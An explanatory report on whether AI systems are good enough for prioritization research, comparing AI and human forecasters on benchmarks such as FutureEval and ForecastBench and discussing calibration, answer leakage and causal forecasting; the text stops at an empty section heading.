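# Are current AI systems good enough for research on what to prioritize?

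## What does prioritization research demand, and why ask whether AI can do it?

Prioritization research is the study of which problems most deserve money, talent and attention. It has been a main activity of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. The EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, defines the core of this research as finding the most pressing problems and comparing ways of acting on them across different fields. Researchers usually consider how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much extra effort would achieve. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write forecasts, literature reviews and long reports, which this research draws on. It is harder to tell whether they do this well than whether they write good code, because a programmer can test code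 by running it but a funder may never learn that a priority was wrong.

A prioritization problem is a choice among very different uses of limited resources, under deep uncertainty about their effects and value. Ordering a to-do list is much easier, because the person with the list knows roughly how long each item will take and what finishing it is worth, and learns within days if the order was a bad one. A health charity that compares malaria nets with malaria vaccines has a harder job, but it still has a common measure, such as years of healthy life gained, and can draw on randomized trials. Once the options also include improving the lives of farmed animals or reducing the risk of nuclear war, there is no agreed measure and there are few trials to consult.

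Few people compare specific projects across different causes. The essay *Doing Prioritization Better* made a rough count of staff at ten effective altruist organizations as of 2025 and estimated that 89% of their prioritization work went into ranking options within a single cause, such as global health. Another 9% went into ranking whole causes, and 2%, or about four full-time researchers, went into comparing specific projects from different causes. This may be partly because the work is hard to do well. Comparisons between causes involve ethical trade-offs and fragile models, and according to the essay they often end in "intuition-jousting between vague qualitative heuristics".

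The broader term "strategic research" covers research meant to settle which problems or actions matter most, as opposed to working on a chosen one. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Macrostrategy research* covers the more speculative end of this research and estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated work on the AI-related part.

### Two projects and $10 million

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a funder has $10 million and can pay for one of two projects. Project A will almost certainly save 2,000 lives, at $5,000 each. Project B will lower the chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people.

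The expected number of lives that B saves is the reduction in probability multiplied by 10 million. B equals A at a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, since 0.0002 × 10,000,000 = 2,000. B is the better choice if the reduction is 0.03 points, which saves 3,000 expected lives, and the worse one if it is 0.01 points, which saves 1,000.

Nobody can observe a change of 0.02 points, so an analyst has to calculate it from other estimates. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of such a pandemic at 2% and thinks B would remove one hundredth of that risk. The product is 0.02 points, so A and B tie. A colleague who accepts everything else but puts the chance at 3% will recommend B, and one who puts it at 1% will recommend A. Most likely, no such pandemic will occur, and all three will still be able to defend their estimates.

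If the funder thinks 0.01 and 0.03 are equally likely, B would save 2,000 lives on average, the same as A. A study that revealed the true figure would let the funder choose B if it is 0.03 and A if it is 0.01, saving 2,500 lives on average. The study is therefore worth 500 lives, or $2.5 million at A's cost per life. A study that identifies the right figure 80% of the time is worth 300 lives, one that is right 60% of the time is worth 100, and one that is right 50% of the time is worth nothing because it is no better than a coin flip.

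Funders who agreed on the numbers could still disagree about which option to choose. If B reduces the risk of a pandemic by 0.02 percentage points, it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing one, so it will almost certainly save nobody. A funder who dislikes long odds might choose A even if B's expected total were higher. Another might choose B even at 1,000 expected lives, on the grounds that a catastrophe of that size would also harm people not yet born.

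### The abilities behind the choice

An analyst advising this funder has to begin by gathering evidence: trial results for A, records of past outbreaks and laboratory accidents for B, and whatever is known about similar projects. The analyst then has to forecast, which in this example means estimating the chance of the pandemic if nobody acts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which uses tabular data and mathematical models, from judgmental forecasting, in which a person or program weighs news, reports and past experience. Pandemics on this scale are too rare for statistics alone, so the analyst's forecast will be largely judgmental.

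Making a causal forecast, which means estimating how much an action would change the probability of an outcome, is a separate ability. Someone can be good at predicting pandemics and have no idea what effect Project B would have on them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an essay on business strategy, arranges such reasoning on a ladder, extending one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the lowest rung, a strategist predicts what will happen if present trends continue. On the second, the strategist uses data on earlier cases to estimate the effect of a familiar action. Higher up, the strategist estimates the effect of an action that nobody has yet tried in that setting, and at the top, the strategist builds a new model of the problem that includes new options. Project A probably belongs on the second rung, because charities will have run something like it many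 times, while Project B belongs at least one rung higher.

The funder also needs someone who can weigh arguments about questions of value, such as how much long odds should count against B and what people owe to future generations. These are conceptual questions, on which people can make progress through argument even though they have no agreed method and no access to a correct answer.

All of this has to stay consistent over a long investigation. A thorough report on one large strategic question can take a researcher a year or more, and conclusions reached in the tenth month may depend on a figure from the first, such as the 2% chance of a pandemic. If the researcher later revises that figure, everything that depends on it has to change too.

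The remaining ability is noticing which question matters most. For example, if another foundation is about to pay for B anyway, the funder's $10 million would change nothing about pandemics, and months spent refining the 0.02 would be wasted. Researchers call this ability research taste, which means picking questions and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. 80,000 Hours lists it first among the research skills the work requires, and describes forecasting skill as helpful but not always essential.

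### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Developers then refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good outputs and penalize it for bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer and supply the reward automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

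A checkable task is one where people can test success quickly and easily, such as writing code that must pass tests or a formal proof. In a judgment task, only informed people can assess the quality of the work, or its quality becomes clear only after years. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say that models typically do worse where nobody can verify the result, because training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. The funder's choice between A and B is a judgment task, since no program can check the recommendation, but parts of it are checkable. An assistant can confirm that a cited trial exists, but not that 0.03 is the right figure for B.

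An agent is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as search and code. Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it plan, keep notes and use those tools. In a forecasting system, for example, the scaffolding guides the model's research and combines several of its probability estimates into one.

Most of what we know about these systems comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it can meaningfully record, which is often below 100. In the largest of the three tests that make up the Conceptual Reasoning Index, models rate the quality of arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation between a model's ratings and those of human experts, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues expect even a flawless judge of arguments to score only about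 85, because the experts do not fully agree with one another. The other two tests have ceilings at or near 100. The argument test carries 60% of the weight, so the ceiling of the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100), and a model that scored 80 would be about 11 points below it.

Scores can also overstate ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for the finding that systems often do better on tests than in practical use, partly because tests leave out the complications of real tasks and partly because the training data for some models included the test questions.

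### Calibration and the Brier score

Of the six abilities, forecasting has the best-developed measures. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call by a large grantmaker for work on AI and forecasting, gives the example that about 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will occur. Calibration alone is not enough. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

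The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to the days when the event happens than to the days when it doesn't. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

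Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events an 85% chance, and 85 of them happen. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0225 for each event that happened and 0.7225 for each one that did not, which averages to 0.1275. If the forecaster had given each event 60%, the squared gaps would be 0.16 and 0.36, for a worse average of 0.19. Alur and colleagues found that language models' estimates also tend to be too close to 50%, often something like 60% where 85% would be right. Their system applies a statistical correction that moves the estimates away from 50%.

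Even the well-calibrated forecaster scores 0.1275 here, because the events are uncertain. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, since one set may be harder. A more serious limitation for prioritization is that small errors about rare events hardly affect the score. If the true chance of the pandemic is 3%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only 0.0004 worse on average than one who says 3%, but in the example that error sends $10 million to the wrong project.

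### Direct tests and proxies

A direct test compares an answer with a known fact, while a proxy compares it with something that should correlate with the truth, such as expert opinion. Most of the abilities have direct tests only for their easier parts.

| Ability | In the example | Direct test | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Trial results, outbreak records | Whether each source exists and supports the claim | Expert ratings of how complete the evidence is |
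| Forecasting | Chance of the pandemic if nobody acts | Brier score on events that resolve soon | For rare or distant events, accuracy on common and near ones |
| Estimating the effect of an action | How far B lowers that chance | Predicting the results of randomized trials | For untried actions, agreement with expert estimates |
| Weighing arguments about values | Long odds, future people | None | Agreement with expert ratings, logical consistency |
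| Keeping a long investigation coherent | Months of linked analysis | Long software projects that must pass tests | Expert grades for research reports |
| Noticing which question matters most | Whether someone else will fund B | None when the choice is made | Whether later researchers took up the same questions |

The proxies also have weaknesses. A model gets credit for sharing the experts' blind spots. A tester can hide everything published after a certain date, ask a model which research directions look promising, and compare its picks with what researchers did next. But that rewards predicting fashion as much as recognizing importance. Forecasting is the most thoroughly tested ability, yet 80,000 Hours considers it optional for some of this work, and there is no direct test of research taste.

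### Who wants to know

Researchers deciding what to study have an immediate reason to ask whether AI can do prioritization research. *Which questions can't we punt?*, from the research group Forethought, argues that some questions can wait if AI will soon multiply the capacity for strategic research. A researcher who overrates AI will leave urgent questions unanswered, but underrating it may mean spending years on work that a model could soon do in an afternoon. 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on this research being easily automated any time soon.

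Other people are trying to make AI help available sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues for speeding up applications that help people anticipate and plan for new challenges. Cooper and colleagues, who work at Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, built their index for a similar reason. They think that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, AI-assisted output might far exceed what people produce unaided, so it matters a great deal whether that happens before or after AI becomes dangerous.

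Coefficient Giving planned to grant about $8–10 million for AI that improves forecasting and reasoning, but in February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would support fewer projects than planned. It wanted forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate. Most people would have no reason to act differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%, whereas an estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax is directly relevant to a decision.

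### Three standards of "good enough"

How good an AI system has to be depends on what the funder plans to do with its answer. The lowest standard is that an expert works better or faster with the system than without it. A model that finds five relevant studies and misreads one has helped if the expert catches the error and checking takes less time than searching would have. Long reports are less certain to save time, because verifying every step of an argument can take nearly as long as writing it.

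A system is equal to an expert if informed judges, reading memos on A and B without knowing who wrote them, rate its memos as highly on average as an expert's. A system could meet this standard and still occasionally write a terrible memo. The standard is also hard to apply where experts disagree about what a good memo would say.

The highest standard is trust without expert review, meaning that the funder could reasonably send the $10 million on the system's recommendation alone. A system as good as an expert might not meet this standard, since few foundations would make a grant of that size on one analyst's unreviewed recommendation. A single model might also advise hundreds of funders at once and lead them all into the same mistake, while human analysts are more likely to make different mistakes.

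Csaszar and colleagues describe a similar progression inside companies, where an AI system might move from analyst to associate, unit manager and finally chief executive. In their view, how much a company will delegate depends more on verified performance than on depth of reasoning, so a company may give pricing software with a good track record considerable freedom, however the software reaches its decisions. They name four conditions for such delegation: people can score the decisions repeatedly, errors can be contained, the goal can be stated precisely, and someone is accountable for the outcome.

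The choice between A and B does poorly on the first three. The feedback may never come, the funder can't get the money back, and reasonable people disagree about what a good outcome would be. The lack of feedback matters most for trust. In the example, following an adviser who is right 60% of the time would save an extra 100 lives and following one who is right 40% of the time would lose 100, but the funder may have no track record to tell them apart.

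## How well does AI forecast events, compared with the best human forecasters?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI systems, but the margin was so small that it may well be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won easily. Commentators disagree about whether AI has already overtaken top humans or professionals still lead, mostly because they rely on tests with different people and questions.

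### How a forecasting system works

Most forecasting systems take a language model through the steps a careful human forecaster would follow. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes one such system in detail and traces how it forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January.

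The first step is to read the question, including the rules for what counts as a yes. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs its own simple bots, using a prompt published in its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. Mistakes at this stage badly hurt a bot's score. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus' review of its own and other research, bots sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

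The next stage is the search for evidence. Murphy's system takes up to ten steps, and at each one the model decides whether to search the web, open a page, look up data or submit its forecast. The model also keeps a running summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions.

Part of the research is finding a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. In the attempt that Murphy traces, the model was forecasting whether WorldAtlas would adopt a new place name by a deadline. It started at 50%, then dropped to 5% after its first search, when it noted that fewer than 1% of renaming attempts succeed. It went up to 65% after learning that the president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. The forecast stayed there for seven more steps. When the model came to submit, it connected two details it had already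 seen, which suggested that WorldAtlas used static map images that might take years to update. It submitted 28%, and the site did not make the change in time.

One line of research can miss what another finds, so many systems make several independent attempts at a question. Murphy's system made five, and only one found the point about static maps. The average forecast was 57%, for a Brier score of 0.32, while the best attempt alone would have scored 0.08. But nobody could have known in advance which attempt to trust, and Murphy found across 400 questions that averaging more attempts made the forecasts more accurate.

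Some builders then adjust the combined forecast using past results. If events that a system put at 60% have happened 70% of the time, the correction raises a 60% forecast to 70%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in forecasts from the first half of 2025. Many builders also limit how extreme a forecast can be. Murphy's system never submits a forecast below 2% or above 98%, which protects it against confident mistakes. But the funder in the earlier example could not use such a system to learn whether the chance of a pandemic was 1% or 2%.

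Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, used a system from FutureSearch to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with an excellent record gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three estimates could be wrong, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

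### Scoring people and machines on the same questions

A comparison is fair only if both sides forecast the same events at about the same time, without copying each other. To calculate a head-to-head score, Metaculus takes the probability each team gave to the actual outcome of each question and computes 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −22, if the event happens. If it doesn't, the bots score about +47, because they gave the actual outcome 40% and the professionals gave it only 25%. An average of zero over many questions means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the professionals did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals, and an average of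 −1.25 means about 1% less.

A live tournament takes months because the events have to happen first. Developers who want faster feedback have their systems forecast past events as if from an earlier date. In these tests, it is hard to keep the outcomes from the model. It may have learned them in training, and telling it to pretend otherwise does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to feign ignorance. Web search can also leak answers, such as when an old article has newer headlines in its sidebar.

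On past questions, the AIA Forecaster of Alur and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Leaked answers could explain a gap this small, since a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would also score 0.108 if leaks gave it the answers to 3% of the questions. Alur and colleagues checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate.

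Newer tests on past events have stronger defenses against leaks of later information. Murphy limited searches and data tools by date, had a second model check the search results, and blocked the sites that settle the questions. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gave agents an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. The agents could also search the live web, but only through a screening model that never saw the question. When agents had only web search, the screening model withheld 16% of the pages. These tests are useful for comparing AI systems, since a leak would probably help all of them. Live tournaments are better evidence on whether AI matches people.

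### FutureEval

The live comparison with the cleanest design is FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus began in 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros, professional forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their track records and clear reasoning, forecast 99 of the questions. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on results on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99 used for the comparison. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

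The Pros and the bots worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots submitted their forecasts in the last 90 minutes before a question closed, so they may have had slightly fresher news. Pros also use language models in their research, so FutureEval does not measure how well people forecast without AI.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
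|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no clear progress over the first four seasons, even though the models behind them were improving. Then almost the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The series has no score for fall 2025, so it is hard to say when in that period this happened.

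In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number (+3.47) and behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Individual Pros look stronger than the team result suggests. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately in spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros held six of the top ten places (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). One reason may be that bots gain more from combining their forecasts. The Pros can already see each other's forecasts, so taking their median adds less new information than taking the median of bots that worked separately. The ranking also adds up points over all questions, which penalizes bots that skip some. Preseen-Chestnut answered only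 71 of the 99 questions in spring and came 15th, although its average score per question would have put it fifth.

Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the ten-bot team had been in 2024. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from bot to bot, but the median of all 274 also reflects many weak forecasters.

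### Why "no significant difference" is not a tie

For summer 2026, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were exactly equal in skill, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with equal skill, but they don't imply a 94% probability that the teams are equal, and they may also be consistent with a modest lead for either team.

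A test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. In FutureEval, for example, the Pros' 8.9-point lead in the fourth quarter of 2024 was not statistically significant either, but they won the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20 points.

Confidence intervals are more informative here. The spring interval excludes a gap close to the one seen in 2025, but it is consistent with anything from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of about 2. For summer, the p-value implies an interval of roughly −6.5 to 6. The summer gap was smaller than the spring gap but measured less precisely, so it is not stronger evidence that the teams are equal. To show that they are equal for practical purposes, Metaculus would have to decide in advance which gap is too small to matter, then ask enough questions for the whole interval to fall within that margin. For a margin of 2 points either way, that would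 take at least three times as many questions if scores varied as they did in spring, and about ten times as many if they varied as they did in summer.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a larger live benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best plain language model.

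In July 2026, the institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a preliminary ranking covering only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

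This comparison is less direct than FutureEval's, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer questions. The institute adjusts the scores using estimates of each question's difficulty, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in fall 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, raises further objections. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data, on which AI has an advantage. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers can enter many systems, and with enough entries one may rank first by luck. But the design handicaps AI in one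 respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that the human score is the median of a group, and groups tend to beat their individual members.

The most important objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. Many see the current market price when they forecast a market question, and one older model's forecasts (GPT-4.5) had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Murphy's results are similar. On a 100-point version of the Brier score where higher is better, repeating the market price scored 81.5 on market questions, Cassi's system scored 82.0, and Murphy's scored 83.8. Murphy's lead over the price could be due to chance.

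A forecasting system that needs a market price is little help to a funder whose question has no market. There is some evidence that current models don't need one. When Wang and colleagues blocked access to prediction-market sites, their best agents still matched the market price on 54 questions from one such site, Polymarket. The sample is small and covers past events, but the result makes it less convincing that copying market prices explains all of AI's performance on ForecastBench.

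### The Metaculus Cup

AI's most visible successes have come in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. As of August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

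De Neufville likens these results to exhibition matches. With only fifty questions, luck can strongly affect the results, and Alexander calls the spring result a statistical dead heat. In a large field, the winner is usually both good and lucky. The Cup is still useful evidence that AI systems can compete with strong human forecasters on questions not chosen to suit them.

### Specialized systems and general models

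The systems near the top of these rankings are specialized, and a general model with a simple prompt does noticeably worse. In the spring Cup, a Claude 4.5 Sonnet bot with Metaculus' standard prompt and a news search came 33rd among 1,130 people. But many participants answer only a few questions, and 33rd place is below the middle among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them.

Until 2025, the choice of model mattered more than the program around it. In the second quarter of that year, a simple bot with OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in FutureEval. The best simple bot came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good program around the model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models, based on the top five specialized bots' lead of 5 to 11 points per question in fall 2025. The spring 2026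 comparison is less clean because Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while its competitors could switch to newer models. Of the ten best-placed builders who answered a survey, nine were using GPT-5.4, while the best Metaculus bot used GPT-5.1.

Hobbyists built seven of the ten best forecasting bots in spring 2026, so building a good one doesn't require a large company. Giving a model more time to reason helps too. In all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version with more reasoning scored higher than the standard version of the same model.

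More recent models still depend heavily on research. Wang and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. On the same 100-point scale, where answering 50% to everything scores 50, Claude Opus 5.5 did best without search, scoring 55. Search raised the scores of all eight models, and the top five reached 57 to 58. These scores are not comparable with Murphy's higher ones, which came from different questions. The models that read the most pages gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points, while two cheaper open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read more and caught up.

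Wang and colleagues also examined the agents' errors. Some agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, some followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and some found the right evidence but applied it to the wrong case. De Neufville mentions that agents also cannot always read web pages that people can.

### Can the probabilities be taken at face value?

A funder who weighs the cost of a project against the chance of a disaster needs an accurate probability, so calibration matters as well as ranking. In December 2025, the evidence suggested that models were poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, without letting them search, in a test called KalshiBench. The average calibration error was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and almost 40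 for GPT-5.2. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15–32% of the time.

The GPT-5.2 figure is probably misleading. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", and 60% of the questions resolved "no", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. It most likely gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, "yes" or "no".

Systems that can search do better. Murphy's system had an average error of about 8 points on 80 past questions. Murphy also found no clear benefit from correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts afterwards, although such corrections had helped the bots of early 2025. The direction of the error also seems to depend on the setup. Nel's models were overconfident when they answered once from memory, but Alur and colleagues found estimates that were too close to 50%.

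Wang and colleagues found that on about a quarter of their questions, the agents did worse on average than if they had answered 50%. This is less bad than it sounds, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave one answer a 75% chance on every question would also be on the wrong side of 50% a quarter of the time. That forecaster would score about 57 on the paper's scale, close to what the leading agents achieved.

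### Do the professionals still lead?

In FutureEval, professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of bots, though their lead may be due to chance. The claim that AI has overtaken top humans usually rests on the Cup, ForecastBench's market questions or trading profits. In the Cup, bots compete against whoever enters, and ForecastBench compares AI with a group of superforecasters who last made predictions in 2024. FutureEval's human forecasters are harder to beat because they are ten hand-picked professionals who answer the same questions as the bots in the same week and can discuss them. A bot can therefore lead the Cup in the same summer that a team of bots finishes just behind the professionals in FutureEval.

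Trading profits are harder to interpret. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Traders can also choose the few questions on which the price looks wrong, while tournament forecasters have to answer every question.

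For someone who needs forecasts, the remaining difference in accuracy matters less than the difference in cost. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of his research and analysis in half an hour. Many organizations could spend $8 on an AI forecast for every question that affects a decision, but few could pay ten professionals to work on each question for three days.

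## Does forecasting skill extend to the questions prioritization depends on?

Nobody has yet shown that forecasting skill extends to these questions. AI systems match top forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, but a funder choosing between projects needs to know what its money would change, sometimes decades from now. Researchers have only begun to test AI on questions about such effects, and they have found weaknesses that don't show up in tournament scores.

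A tournament question about pandemics might be whether the World Health Organization will declare an emergency before July. The funder in the earlier example, who can save 2,000 lives with Project A or slightly reduce the risk of a pandemic with Project B, must answer a harder question. It is conditional, because the answer depends on whether B is funded, and causal, because the funder cares about the difference B makes. The pandemic would be a rare event and may be decades away. If B relies on a new technology, it may also have no precedent.

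*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, 2026) warns that extrapolating from test results to real-world forecasting is difficult. It is most difficult for strategic questions. According to Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools, base rates are least useful for some of the most important questions. Forethought also proposes tools that would explore many possible futures, but nobody can check these scenarios until the date they describe, such as 2030.

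Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China are to sign a treaty that slows down AI and uses cryptography to verify what data centers are doing. The systems gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement has put money and effort into such a treaty, discounted both estimates because the question was so unlike those on which the systems have a track record. The argument is reasonable, but Alexander admits it is also convenient. Even if the 1% estimate were reliable, whether the work deserves funding would depend on how much the money would raise the treaty's chances and how much the treaty would achieve.

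### Why ordinary scoring cannot help

Suppose Project B would lower the chance of the pandemic by 0.03 percentage points, from 2% to 1.97%. B is then the better choice. An analyst who thinks B would lower it by only 0.01 points, to 1.99%, will recommend A, which saves 1,000 fewer lives in expectation than B.

This mistake barely changes the Brier score. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to chance and is the same for every forecaster. The second term is the penalty for being wrong, which here is 0.0002², or 0.00000004.

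Asking more questions would be impractical, because a tester would need nearly 8 million independent questions of this kind to tell the two estimates apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). For comparison, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,417 questions that can detect a difference of 0.004, which is 100,000 times as large as the one here. Other scoring rules have the same problem, because each outcome provides so little evidence about which estimate was right. The logarithmic score, for example, punishes errors about rare events more heavily but would need about as many questions.

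The funder will never see what would have happened without B. Any evidence that an AI system can estimate B's effect therefore has to come from other questions, where effects are larger or researchers can observe what happens both with and without an intervention.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It can differ widely from a causal forecast when a third factor influences both events (confounding).

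In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because voters may turn to them when the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and a bad economy tends to last.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Before the election, the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The Democrats win 70% of the time if it is bad and 30% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 80% of the time, and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. After a Republican win it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Both conditional forecasts are correct and they differ by 24 points, even though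 the election has no effect on the economy.

The remedy is to compare cases that differ only in who wins. Under either party, the chance is 80% if the economy was already bad and 20% if it was good. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations. No human forecaster would work through them all, but an AI system could for about $8,000, at the $8 per forecast that Alexander paid earlier in the year.

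This only works if the list includes every important confounder and the individual forecasts are accurate. It also goes wrong if one of the factors is a result of the action, since holding that factor fixed hides part of the effect. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

The available evidence on plain conditional forecasts isn't encouraging. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.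 The institute is working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to one such product, explains that the system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run, because estimates from separate runs can diverge. This precaution is sensible, since when Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on difficult questions, its answers to a single question typically varied by about 8 percentage points. If the funder got its two pandemic estimates from separate runs, variation close to that size would hide an effect of 0.02 points.

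### Replaying a game with one change

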